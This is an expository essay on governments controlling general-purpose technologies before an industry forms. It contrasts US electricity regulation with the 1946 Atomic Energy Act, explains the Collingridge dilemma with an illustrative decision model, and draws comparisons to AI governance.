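# State control of general-purpose technologies before an industry exists

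## What is state control of a technology before an industry exists?

State control of a technology before an industry exists, or pre-emptive control, means owning, restricting or steering the technology before private firms depend on it. The United States did this with atomic energy and took the opposite approach with electricity.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* dates the start of commercial electric power in the United States to 4 September 1882, when Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station began supplying customers in New York City. By 1902 the country had 3,620 central stations, according to Hopkins and Bond's *Scientific American Reference Book*. Private owners held 2,805 of them and took in about 92 percent of the earnings, while municipalities held the other 815.

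Public authority over these companies was local and uneven. The Wisconsin Legislative Council's *Overview of Wisconsin's Public Utility Regulatory System* (2017) describes how cities in that state granted franchises, which were permissions to operate inside the city limits. Some cities let several companies compete to provide the same service, while others gave one company a monopoly. Franchises lasted anywhere from a few years to fifty or more. Customers complained about cost and reliability, and the cities lacked the technical staff to judge an increasingly complicated service. In 1907, twenty-five years after Pearl Street opened, the state legislature gave a state commission power over rates and service and, in exchange, protected each company from competition. Few companies chose to swap their city franchises for the new state permits, so in 1911 the legislature converted all the franchises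 by law. Other states set up their own commissions. According to a chapter in Glaeser and Goldin's *Corruption and Reform* (2006), most American gas and electric companies were subject to state and federal regulation by 1940. That year's census found electric light in 78.7 percent of occupied homes.

The regulators could set the industry's prices, but its stations, wires and companies already existed.

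The United States put atomic energy under state control before an atomic power industry existed. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material (plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that can release large amounts of energy in a chain reaction) and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. A company that wanted to sell atomic power in 1947 therefore could not own plutonium or enriched uranium.

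### General-purpose technologies

Electricity is what economists call a general-purpose technology. The idea goes back to a paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, which circulated from 1992 and appeared in a journal in 1995. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), which draws on Bresnahan's later work, lists three characteristics: wide use, continued technical improvement, and innovation in the sectors that apply the technology.

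Electricity is the plainest example of wide use. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey suggest getting a rough sense of this by noting what stops working when a whole city loses power. Their example of continued improvement is the electronic computer, which changed greatly between 1945 and 1950 and was different again by 1955.

A technology can prompt inventions in other sectors. Electricity, for example, led to inventions in factories that the engineers who improved generators did not have to foresee. A steam-powered factory ran its machines off a central drive shaft, and the machines that needed the most power had to stand near it. Once each machine had its own electric motor, the owner could arrange the machines in the order of the work. That layout, together with new machine tools that could cut hardened steel, made Henry Ford's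 assembly line possible.

A general-purpose technology is one that much of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts inventions in the sectors that adopt it. Some economic historians doubt that the category is useful. Alexander Field, whose objections Bekar and colleagues discuss, asks whether steam, electricity and computers have enough in common to share a label. He also points out that the felt-tipped pen has many uses but little economic importance, while the cotton gin had large effects with only one use. Bekar and colleagues exclude the pen by adding the condition that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes, since the pen has many. They concede that the boundary is a matter of degree, so some technologies will always fall just short of it.

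A second dispute is over whether general-purpose technologies raise productivity as they spread. Many models predict a jump. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century and found no general boost from electric power; the gains varied widely. Bekar and colleagues argue that productivity should not be part of the definition. They cite lasers, which are used everywhere from hospitals to shop counters but caused no upheaval because they fitted into the existing economy. This dispute matters less for state control than for growth theory. A government that wants to restrict a technology has to consider how many people have built on it and how hard it would be for them to go back, and both can be serious problems even where productivity has not risen.

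### What counts as pre-emptive control, and by what means

Under the definition's key phrase, "before private firms depend on it", an industry begins when firms come to depend on the technology, which may be long after its invention. For example, engineers had worked on the dynamo for decades before anyone could sell electric power commercially.

Later regulation and nationalization both apply to an existing industry, whose companies already have plants and customers. Regulation, such as Wisconsin's law of 1907, sets rules for those companies, while nationalization takes them into public ownership, usually for a price. Wisconsin law allows a small local version of nationalization, in which a city may buy its utility at a price the state commission sets. Ordinary research funding can come as early as pre-emptive control, but it leaves the researchers, and everyone who reads their work, free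 to use the results as they like. It becomes control when the government uses the money to decide what people build or who may have it. One statute can include both ordinary research funding and control. The 1946 Act took plants and materials into state hands, but it also directed the Commission to pay for private research and not to restrict publication of the results any further than the law already did.

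Governments have seven main levers for early control, and they often pull several together:

- Ownership: the state holds the plants or the material itself and forbids others to hold them.
- Secrecy: the state forbids people who know how the technology works to publish or pass on what they know.
- Licences: private people may build, trade or use the technology only with a permission that the state can refuse or withdraw.
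- Control of inputs: the state restricts something that every builder needs, as Congress did in 1946 with uranium and thorium once they had left the ground.
- Purchase: the state buys so much of the early output that producers make what it wants.
- Moratorium: researchers or lawmakers halt a kind of research or use for a time, by agreement or by law.
- International agreement: several states accept the same limits, so that work forbidden in one country does not simply move to another.

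### Why generality makes control harder

Many of the technologies that governments have wanted to control are dual-use, meaning they have both civil and military uses. In atomic energy, for example, the same kinds of material are used for medical treatment, research and bombs. Congress therefore let the Atomic Energy Commission distribute fissionable material for research and therapy, but never enough for the recipient to build a weapon. This limit was workable because a bomb needs a minimum amount of material, which officials can weigh.

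A general-purpose technology seldom has a clear threshold at which it becomes dangerous. The same electric motor can drive a lathe in a toy factory or an artillery shell factory, and no number of motors marks the point where the danger begins. Scholars of artificial intelligence have met the same difficulty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz reports a common objection to such lessons, that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has applications across the economy and society. One of the studies argues that any future scheme to verify limits on AI will need better technical means of telling civilian systems from military ones.

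The number of uses alone makes a general-purpose technology difficult to control. An opinion article, The Spectator's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025), describes an imaginary national Department of Electricity, founded in 1900 and told to write a single code covering every use of electric power. The department would have had to make rules for houses, aeroplanes, telephones, toys and toasters, and the article concludes that it would have failed. Industrial countries instead put electrical rules into building codes and product standards, one use at a time.

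This is a persuasive argument against a single rulebook. It is weaker against narrower control, since a government could in principle have owned every generating station without regulating toasters. The article treats the Atomic Energy Commission as the real counterpart of its imaginary department because the Commission oversaw both the civil and the military uses of atomic energy. The Commission's job was probably easier because there turned out to be so few uses. According to the article, many of the peaceful uses that enthusiasts promised in the 1940s and 1950s never arrived.

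Restricting a technology that has no close substitute harms every sector that has adopted it, including hospitals and shops that have no part in the danger. Their many owners have good reason to object. Some of the losses can't be seen when the decision is made. A government that held back electric motors in 1890 would also have held back the assembly line, but no one could have raised that objection because the assembly line didn't exist yet.

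Both problems are smallest at the start, when a technology is crude and few people use it, but that is also when its effects are hardest to know. This is called the Collingridge dilemma.

### Acting on a forecast

A government that means to act before an industry exists has to judge in advance whether a technology will be general-purpose, and the record of such judgements is mixed. Bekar and colleagues hold that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, with no definite moment of change in between. People had built computers and the internet for specific jobs, so the breadth of their eventual use came as a surprise. Observers recognised the potential of biotechnology and nanotechnology early. Hydrogen fuel cells had much of the same promise, but so far engineers have not made them efficient enough for widespread use.

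Atomic energy is the case where a government acted early and the economic forecast failed. In the opening section of the 1946 Act, Congress expected the new source of energy to cause "profound changes in our present way of life", but admitted that the effect of civilian uses "cannot now be determined". Eight years later Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Thomas Wellock, the historian who wrote the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, concluded that Strauss meant fission, the process in ordinary reactors. Wellock found no evidence in Strauss's papers for the later claim by some defenders that Strauss was talking about fusion.

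Many people knew better at the time. Arjun Makhijani, a critic of nuclear power, quotes General Electric's director of research as saying in 1951 that atomic power was "expensive power, not cheap power". After the speech, the president of an Ohio electric company called Strauss's phrase a myth because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Strauss had told the science writers that "a serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions", and that he was speaking only as a private person. But a government that takes control of a technology early relies on a prediction, even if it doesn't announce one.

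The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that renewable and nuclear sources together produced 43 percent of the world's electricity in 2025. Renewables alone produced 34 percent, which leaves about 9 percent for nuclear power. Nuclear power's share was 18 percent in the United States and 23 percent in the European Union. The nuclear industry is substantial, but it is one of several sources of electricity, and customers cannot distinguish its electricity from the rest.

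This is an imperfect test of the forecast, because state control may itself have held the technology back. According to The Spectator, many energy analysts blame the Commission and its successor for the slow licensing of new plants. The case for control in 1946 also rested on more than the economic forecast. Congress called the military significance of the atomic bomb "evident", and Hiroshima had already demonstrated it. A government considering control of a technology that has not yet proved dangerous has much less evidence to act on.

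With hindsight, we can judge which of the technologies that states have tried to control early are general-purpose. There is little dispute about microelectronics. Helpman and Trajtenberg (1996), in *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, call semiconductors the dominant general-purpose technology of the age. The internet is on the National Science Board's list of such technologies, and Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, rank information technology and electricity as perhaps the two most important so far. The status of genetic engineering is slightly less settled. Bekar and colleagues count biotechnology as general-purpose from the point when scientists could cut DNA at chosen places, sort the fragments and join them together, though they also describe it as still emerging. AI is also classed as general-purpose in much of the literature that Hatz reviews.

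The telegraph, the telephone and radio are borderline cases of general-purpose technologies. Each mainly does one job, carrying messages or sound over a distance, but Bekar and colleagues prefer a broad definition that includes single-use technologies such as the railway if most of the economy relies on them. Atomic energy and cryptography, the craft of keeping messages secret, are best treated as comparisons. Atomic energy is useful because state control of it was so extensive, and cryptography because it was largely mathematics, so there was no ore or plant for the state to buy.

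## Why is early control easier, and what conditions does it need?

The Collingridge dilemma is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology who published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. Many later writers have taken the dilemma as a reason for governments to step in early, but Collingridge himself recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be mistakes.

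### What is unknown early and fixed later

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets out the argument that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they can foresee them and can change the technology. While the technology is new, they can change it but don't know what to change. By the time they know, the technology is mature and changing it takes a great deal of time and money.

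In Collingridge's example, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how cars were built and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol, the dependence on a finite fuel or the changes in social life. These effects are now obvious, but the car is very hard to change. Collingridge called this growing resistance to change entrenchment. Other technologies have adapted to the car, so changing it means changing them too. Investors have put money into refineries and garages, families have bought houses they can reach only by road, and workers in car plants could lose their jobs.

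Technical standards also become harder to change over time. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, gives the example of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. A different initial design might have made it harder for authoritarian governments to censor the internet. By the time censorship was a visible problem, networks all over the world relied on the existing design.

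*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the difficulty of late control to the constituencies that gather around a technology and want it to continue. Leaded petrol had such a constituency. According to Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, the lead additive was in 90 percent of American petrol between 1930 and 1976. The industry ignored early warnings, and as the product became more profitable it financed scientists who were willing to support it. The findings of Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge used the term "Kehoe problem" for the general problem that a few experts can dominate a field and set its agenda.

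Leaded petrol doesn't fit the dilemma neatly, because the warnings came early and an interested party had reason to dispute them. The law review article describes a related argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about fisheries. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely catch, and those who profit from fishing press officials to settle the doubt in favour of a larger catch. If a government waits for better evidence, incumbents, the firms already earning money from the technology, may help produce it.

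### Collingridge's remedy and its later readers

Collingridge thought that nobody could forecast the social effects of a new technology reliably enough to act on the forecast, so he worked instead on how to keep a mature technology open to change. He called a decision corrigible, meaning easy to correct, if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does little damage and costs little to undo.

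Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) explains that when nobody knows what a mistake would cost to remedy, an option with low fixed costs is better because there is less to write off. A system of many small units is also easier to change than one with a few large ones. Collingridge studied high-rise housing built from factory-made parts, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. He treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and a need for specialised infrastructure as warning signs. These features can make a technology cheaper per unit when the decision to build it was right, but they make a wrong decision very expensive.

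He also described how a forecast of demand can make itself come true. Electricity planners assume generous growth in demand as a precaution and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so demand does grow. The planners then conclude that building too little would have been the costly mistake, and they never test the alternative of smaller stations or more efficient use.

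Croy objects that corrigibility costs money and that someone has to decide how much to spend on it. An engineer in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. If mistakes turned out to be rare or trivial, the money spent guarding against them would be wasted. An urgent goal, such as a cure for AIDS, can also justify a less flexible approach. Collingridge's remedy requires some ability to predict, which he had denied anyone had.

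Croy answers that ignorance comes in degrees. The effects of an electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car in 1908, because by 1990 drivers had eighty years of experience with cars. He proposes a more modest rule, that developers working on several versions of a technology should keep some that are easy to correct. This seems a sensible amendment. It also matters for state control, since a government rarely knows nothing about a technology it is considering restricting.

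Genus and Stirling object more to how later scholars have used Collingridge's dilemma than to its logic. They argue that those scholars constantly cite the dilemma but neglect the rest of his work, which was about giving a say to people usually left out of decisions about technology. On their reading, he wanted to move power away from incumbents, and he valued inclusion, openness, diversity, small steps, flexibility and reversibility. They conclude that democracy is the most responsible way to govern innovation. They also say Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how weak groups could influence a decision against strong ones. His preference for small steps is also poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which may need large and rapid ones.

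Read this way, Collingridge's dilemma explains why early control is easier, but it doesn't show that early control is wise. His work also gives reasons against a government owning a technology from the start. A state monopoly reduces the number of options under development and creates an incumbent of its own. It often relies on secrecy, which Collingridge listed among the rules that protect official experts from criticism.

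### Is waiting really so dangerous?

Two lines of criticism suggest that governments can often wait. The law review article argues from experience that the dilemma is less severe than it sounds. A new technology may do harm in ways regulators already understand, such as through smoke, waste or energy use. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to clean them up, yet over forty years industrial countries greatly reduced many kinds of pollution. The article concedes that this works only where the environment can survive the delay.

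Even nuclear power, which Collingridge thought showed the dilemma most strongly, has a better safety record than its critics expected in the 1970s. The article gives three reasons: engineers can build in several layers of protection, the risk is concentrated in a few plants run by competent organisations, and people widely accept that it needs controlling. According to the article, control is harder where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities, or where the harm depends on how people and politicians respond to it. General-purpose technologies often have both features.

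The other criticism comes from Adam Thierer, an American writer on technology policy, and others who distrust precaution. They object that early restriction prevents benefits nobody can yet foresee. Restricting the electric motor early, for example, could have prevented the assembly line that followed it.

The law review article and the critics of precaution make opposite assumptions about innovation. The article assumes that benefits are usually concrete and immediate and go to identifiable people, while harms are delayed and spread across society, so a government left to itself will do too little about them. Thierer and other critics worry about benefits that are themselves delayed and spread out. The article is probably right about ordinary products, because the maker knows what the product is for and can lobby on its behalf. But a general-purpose technology also prompts inventions in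 other sectors, and the future inventors do not yet know they have anything to lose. Both the harms and a large part of the benefits are therefore not yet visible early on.

### A decision model

A small model shows how these considerations combine. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. A government chooses between restricting a technology now and waiting to see what it does. Let

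- p be the chance that the technology is harmful;
- B the benefit lost by restricting a technology that is in fact harmless, including whatever the government spends on the restriction;
- E the cost of early control when the technology is harmful;
- L the cost of the harm plus the cost of late control;
- s the chance that early control works.

If the government waits, its expected loss is pL. If it acts early, it loses B when the technology is harmless. When the technology is harmful it pays E, and it still suffers L if the control fails. Its expected loss is then (1 − p)B + p[E + (1 − s)L]. Acting early is better when this is smaller than pL, which works out as

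p > B / (B + sL − E), provided that sL > E.

If sL is smaller than E, early control costs more than the harm it can be expected to prevent, so the government should wait, no matter how likely the harm is.

| Case | B | E | L | s | Act early if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control certain to work | 20 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Control likely to fail | 20 | 10 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Much greater harm | 20 | 10 | 300 | 1 | 0.06 |
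| Much greater lost benefit | 200 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Late correction made cheap | 20 | 10 | 40 | 1 | 0.40 |

An 18 percent chance of harm is enough to justify control that is certain to work, but if control has only a 30 percent chance of working, the government needs to think harm is as likely as not. A government that cannot enforce its restriction therefore has a weak case even when the harm would be serious, though arguments about early control tend to focus on how bad the harm could be.

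Thierer's objection is about B, the lost benefit. If a technology is general-purpose and B is ten times as large, the threshold rises to 0.69. Collingridge's remedy reduces L, because a technology that is easy to correct later does less damage before someone corrects it, so there is less reason to restrict it at the start. Similarly, if a government can lift a ban quickly once the technology looks safe, B is smaller. With B at 5 and the other values as in the first row, the threshold falls to 0.05. This is one attraction of a moratorium, which is temporary by definition.

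Collingridge would have rejected this exercise. As Croy explains, he thought that decisions about new technologies are made under ignorance, where nobody can put a number on p, and he opposed methods that choose the highest expected gain. His objection is a good reason not to put a government's guesses into the formula and treat the result as an answer. The model is more useful for working out what someone who favours early control must believe. The model also leaves out the option of waiting a year or two to learn more, which can be better than acting at once or leaving the technology alone until the harm arrives.

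### Seven conditions for early control

Seven conditions raise s, the chance that control works, or lower E, its cost. A government can probably manage without one or two of them if the others are strong.

Secrecy raises s because people cannot copy what they do not know about. It is easiest at the beginning, when only a few people know the important results and nobody has published them. Vermeer notes that, in the case of nuclear weapons, a leaked secret cannot become secret again, and a determined research programme can reach the same result without a leak. Secrecy therefore delays others, and the delay is longer when the discovery is harder to repeat. It also keeps out critics who might have noticed that the government was wrong about the danger.

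When expertise is concentrated, a government can hire most of the people who understand a technology, or at least know who they are. Concentrated expertise lowers E, since there are fewer people to watch, and raises s, since an outsider who wants to build the technology has nobody to learn from. Some of what experts know is tacit, meaning that it is learned by practice and hard to pass on in writing, so publication does not immediately let outsiders catch up. The advantage shrinks as the experts train students. Concentrated expertise also brings the Kehoe problem, since a government that relies on a few experts will repeat their errors.

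The absence of incumbents mainly lowers E. Where no firm has built a plant, the government has no one to compensate and no customers to cut off. It also raises s, because nobody has both the money and the motive to fight the restriction in court or press the legislature to repeal it. American controls on encryption, the use of codes to protect data, had some support from universities and industry around 1980. Vermeer describes how that support declined as banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption. These organizations used the technology but did not make it, which suggests that a government should watch for customers who depend on a technology as well as firms that sell it.

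A physical chokepoint is a scarce input, plant or supplier that anyone building the technology must use. It raises s because inspectors can count and weigh objects, and it lowers E because they can watch a few sites instead of the whole population. Vermeer considers controls on non-physical things, such as software and scientific knowledge, often necessary but not sufficient. Governments that gained some control over the internet did so through the equipment that carries its traffic. A chokepoint is most useful when few other people want the input. Restricting a rare metal with one use is easier than restricting a machine found in every office, because restricting the machine means interfering with a great many harmless owners.

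If the state is the main funder of a technology, it can attach conditions to the money and can stop a line of work by declining to fund it. Refusing a grant is much easier than closing a factory, so E is low. Being the main funder raises s only while researchers have no alternative. A government may also choose not to use the control that funding gives it. The American government paid for the early internet and was one of its first important customers, but by Vermeer's account it left the design decisions to others. Different parts of a government can also disagree. The National Security Agency, the American code-making and code-breaking service, tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research.

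A shared belief in the danger raises s because worried people restrain themselves and report others who do not. It also lowers E because the government then needs fewer inspectors. Vermeer compares two moratoria in genetics. In the 1970s, a small community of researchers agreed to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms because they feared creating dangerous microbes. When scientists later called for a halt to inheritable changes to human embryos, more people had a stake, the dispute was partly about ethics, and many leading scientists opposed the call. People seem to agree more easily on a narrow question of safety than on whether something is right.

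Finally, early control works better when no rival state is close behind. If another country will soon build the technology anyway, restricting it at home may remove the benefits and leave most of the harm, so s is low. E is high because the government may lose a military or commercial lead. American companies lost part of the software market to foreign competitors whose governments did not restrict encryption in the same way. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge listed competition between states among the obstacles to changing course. When everyone is competing to develop the same technology, few people consider whether there is a better alternative. An international agreement can substitute for a long lead, though each state then has to trust the others or verify their compliance.

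Some conditions for early control weaken over time as secrets leak, experts train students, firms appear, private money arrives and rivals catch up. But a shared belief in the danger often grows, because it tends to need evidence, which comes with use. The best time for early control is therefore after people are convinced of the danger and before an industry has grown. For many technologies this time may never come. It came for atomic energy because the bomb demonstrated the danger in 1945, when no company was yet selling atomic power.

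Control also needs all its conditions to hold at once. Suppose it works only if nobody at home leaks the knowledge, nobody finds a way round the chokepoint and no other country builds the technology, and that each condition has an independent two in three chance of holding. The chance that all three hold is then about 0.3, the value that raised the threshold to 0.50 in the table. A government can therefore be fairly confident about each condition even when the scheme as a whole will probably fail.

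### How other comparisons line up

*Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan's 2017 study for Harvard's Belfer Center, compares nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology by their destructive potential, cost, complexity, potential for both military and civil use, and how difficult they are to spy on or monitor. Cost and complexity correspond roughly to concentrated expertise, and they help explain why the state is sometimes the only one paying. A chokepoint is useful largely because it is easy to monitor. In the model, destructive potential is part of L and civil usefulness is part of B.

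Allen and Chan's factors are mostly properties of the technology. Several of the seven conditions instead depend on when a government acts, such as whether firms already rely on the technology or whether a rival is about to catch up. The same technology can go from controllable to uncontrollable in ten years with no change in its destructive potential. Allen and Chan also wrote as advisers on American security and counted preserving the country's technological lead among the goals of policy, whereas in the list of conditions a lead is something that makes control easier.

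Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI. He rated them on four characteristics.

| Characteristic | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
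| High barriers to competing | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer's "No" for dual use under genetic engineering describes policy in the 1970s, and he deliberately treats weapons as a separate subject. The science itself can serve both civil medicine and biological weapons.

Vermeer's analysis matches the seven conditions on two important points. He puts great weight on consensus about the norms for a technology, which is close to a shared belief in the danger, and on physical assets that a government can control. High barriers to competing overlap with concentrated expertise. The main disagreement is about private firms. Their absence is an advantage in the list, while Vermeer thinks that governments cannot avoid dealing with the private sector over the most important technologies and that governance succeeds more often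 when they prepare for it.

Part of this disagreement comes from different definitions of success. Vermeer asks whether a technology was governed well, and the early internet is one of his best examples, although the government handed most of the decisions to others. As a case of pre-emptive control, the internet is an example of a government giving up power it had. Vermeer also defines a governance failure as a bad outcome that results from a breach of existing controls. A government with few controls can hardly fail by that standard, which makes the internet look better governed and encryption, where the government tried to control a great deal, look worse.

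Neither comparison can show which factor matters most, because four cases are too few to separate several causes and nuclear technology has nearly every feature that would help a government control it. Vermeer's table does suggest that physical assets may matter. He judges the governance of nuclear technology and the internet mostly successful, and the 1970s pause in genetic research a success, and all three had physical assets that someone could control. Encryption, which he treats as a warning, had none.

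Genetic engineering also shows the limit of this pattern. Research on human embryos requires physical materials, takes place in laboratories and clinics, and is subject to strict laws. Yet in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. He had broken Chinese ministry rules, and other researchers knew about the work and did not stop it.

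## How did the United States close atomic energy to private firms in 1946?

When the war ended in August 1945, the United States government already owned almost everything needed to make atomic energy. The Army's Manhattan Project had spent three years building the plants, producing the fissionable material and making the bombs. President Truman put the cost at two billion dollars when he announced the bombing of Hiroshima. At the project's peak in 1944, more than 120,000 people worked on it, most of them for contractors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 therefore took little from private owners, and its main effect was to stop private firms from becoming owners later.

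### What the government held in 1945

The material for the bombs came from two sites. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, workers separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, from the common form, uranium-238. At Hanford in Washington State, three reactors turned uranium-238 into plutonium. Scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the weapons.

Private companies ran the plants as contractors. Union Carbide operated one of the separation plants at Oak Ridge, and DuPont built and operated Hanford. The government paid their costs and a fee, which in DuPont's case was one dollar. The companies did not own the plants or the uranium and plutonium made there.

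DuPont wanted to leave as soon as the war ended. The Department of Energy's *Postscript* describes how General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, extended the other main operating contracts to the middle of 1947 but had to replace DuPont at Hanford. General Electric agreed to take over, in a deal under which it would also build and run a government-owned laboratory near its home plant at Schenectady, New York, where it could work on atomic power. The government kept legal ownership of everything, but it had to offer General Electric this work in return for the company's engineers.

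The government's atomic program deteriorated while Congress debated. Scientists were leaving Los Alamos, and the Army concluded that the laboratory could no longer keep the more complex plutonium bomb ready for use. The graphite in the Hanford reactors was swelling, so the Army put one reactor on standby in March 1946 and cut the power of the other two. According to the Department of Energy, little more than remnants of the wartime organization remained by early 1947.

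### From the May-Johnson bill to the McMahon bill

The War Department began drafting a law before anyone had tested an atomic bomb. Truman sent the May-Johnson bill, named after its sponsors, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, to Congress on 3 October 1945 and asked for quick passage. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the bill would give a new commission sole custody of all raw materials, plants, technical information and patents connected with fissionable material. Anyone who shared atomic information could go to prison or pay a fine of up to $100,000. Civilians would normally hold the commission's two most powerful posts, but the President could appoint military officers in some circumstances.

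Groves wanted the bill, and so did Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had led the government's wartime research. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that they told the House that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power. Three of the project's most famous physicists, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, thought the bill acceptable, but many of the scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge did not.

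May allowed one day of public hearings, on 9 October, which turned an internal disagreement into a campaign. Leo Szilard, Edward Condon and Harold Urey, who had all worked on the project, called the short hearing a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". Szilard and others went to Washington, and May agreed to a second day. Scientists formed a federation with a small office and one secretary. According to the American Physical Society, the four main project sites arranged for representatives to meet senators three times a week. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large federation of trade unions supported the scientists.

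The scientists wanted civilians in charge, freedom to publish and to talk to colleagues abroad, and more attention to peaceful uses. They feared that strict rules would keep young people out of the field. According to the Nuclear Museum, Edward Levi, a Chicago law professor they asked for help, objected that the bill amounted to a government judgement about how best to do research. The dispute was mainly over which part of the state should have control and how much it should keep secret. The scientists were not campaigning for private ownership of reactors or plutonium.

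Truman withdrew his support before the end of November. On 20 December Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut who chaired a new special committee on atomic energy, introduced a substitute bill. It gave control to full-time civilian commissioners and favoured the spread of scientific information. According to Atomic Archive, Groves opposed the bill because he thought its security provisions were weak, it gave the military too small a part, and eminent people would be more willing to serve part-time.

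The McMahon bill became much stricter over the next seven months. *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013) attributes the change largely to a spy scare. In February Groves leaked to the press that Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet defector, had exposed a spy ring in Canada. Groves did not think the ring had learned anything very important, but the news badly weakened the opponents of secrecy. In April McMahon's committee added a Military Liaison Committee and the category of Restricted Data, meaning nuclear information that is secret unless the government releases it. The House then added FBI investigations of people with access to such data and a death penalty for the worst disclosures, and both remained in the final Act.

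According to Wellerstein, by the time of the vote few legislators still thought the bill too restrictive. The scientists had secured civilian control, but with much less openness than they had argued for. Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946, and the Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

### The quarrel over patents

Patents caused the only serious fight over private property. An inventor who wants a patent must describe the invention fully enough for a skilled person to copy it, and the government then publishes the description. An ordinary patent on a better way to make plutonium would therefore have made the method available to anyone in the world.

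James Newman and Byron Miller describe the conflict as insiders in *Patents and Atomic Energy*. Newman had been counsel to McMahon's committee, and Miller had been a lawyer in the office whose director advised Truman on the May-Johnson bill. They report that the Patent Office had kept sensitive applications secret during the war, but probably had no power to do so for applications filed in peacetime. Some critics of the Senate bill suggested permanently secret patents. Newman and Miller thought this absurd, because nobody could sensibly conduct a lawsuit over a patent the parties were not allowed to discuss.

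The Army had taken patents seriously. Captain Robert Lavender, the chief patent adviser to the government's wartime research office, told the senators that applications covered every detail of the project, including the bomb, and that the Patent Office kept them in separate safes. When McMahon asked why anyone needed to patent the bomb, Lavender explained that outside scientists would file applications as soon as they heard about it, and that whoever filed first had an advantage.

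The House replaced the Senate's patent section with a version that made no provision for secrecy, even though it also voted for the death penalty for disclosing atomic secrets, a contrast that Newman and Miller pointed out. The Senate version prevailed when the two chambers met to settle their differences. Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition* credits the outcome to a ninety-minute speech by Senator Eugene Millikin of Colorado. Its title suggests a commercial motive, but Miller, whom it quotes, said Millikin had studied the objections and decided that only the Senate version would protect secrecy and serve the public, which had paid for the whole field.

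### What the Act put in the state's hands

The law review article *Nuclear Power* describes the core of the technology as a government monopoly under the 1946 Act. The Act's controls were loosest on mining and tightest on the stages where someone could make or use the material for a bomb.

| Item | Who could own it | What a private person could do |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium or thorium in private ground | The landowner | Prospect and mine |
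| Uranium or thorium after mining | Private owners | Buy, sell or export it with a licence |
| Fissionable material | The Commission only | Hold it with permission, in less than bomb-sized amounts |
| Plants able to make enough for a bomb | The Commission only | Run them under contract |
| Small research facilities | Private owners | Use them, though any fissionable material they made belonged to the Commission |
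| Devices that use atomic energy | Private owners | Make or use them with a licence, if they produced no fissionable material |
| Atomic weapons | The government only | Make them only with the Commission's authority |

The Commission's ownership of fissionable material took effect automatically and covered whatever anyone produced later. Congress promised to compensate anyone who lost an interest in such material. The Commission could let a former owner keep the material on the premises, but without title to it. Sixty days after the Act took effect, possessing the material without permission became a crime. The Act also forbade people to take part "directly or indirectly" in producing fissionable material outside the United States, so a company could not avoid the rule by going abroad.

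Congress left uranium mining partly in private hands because the government needed prospectors. The law let the Commission guarantee a price for ore and barred it from demanding reports that would discourage prospecting. The Commission could also refuse a licence to sell mined ore, and it could buy or seize whatever supplies it needed. On public land, the government kept the uranium, subject to existing claims. If the Commission took uranium that a miner had dug up there, it paid for the work and a reasonable profit but not for the value of the uranium in the ground.

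The Act barred patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and revoked those that already existed. If an invention also had other uses, its owner lost patent rights only for the atomic use. Newman and Miller give the example of a high-vacuum pump, which was useful both for separating uranium and in ordinary industry. The patent holder could still stop a competitor from copying the pump for ordinary customers, but the Commission could license another manufacturer to make it for Oak Ridge.

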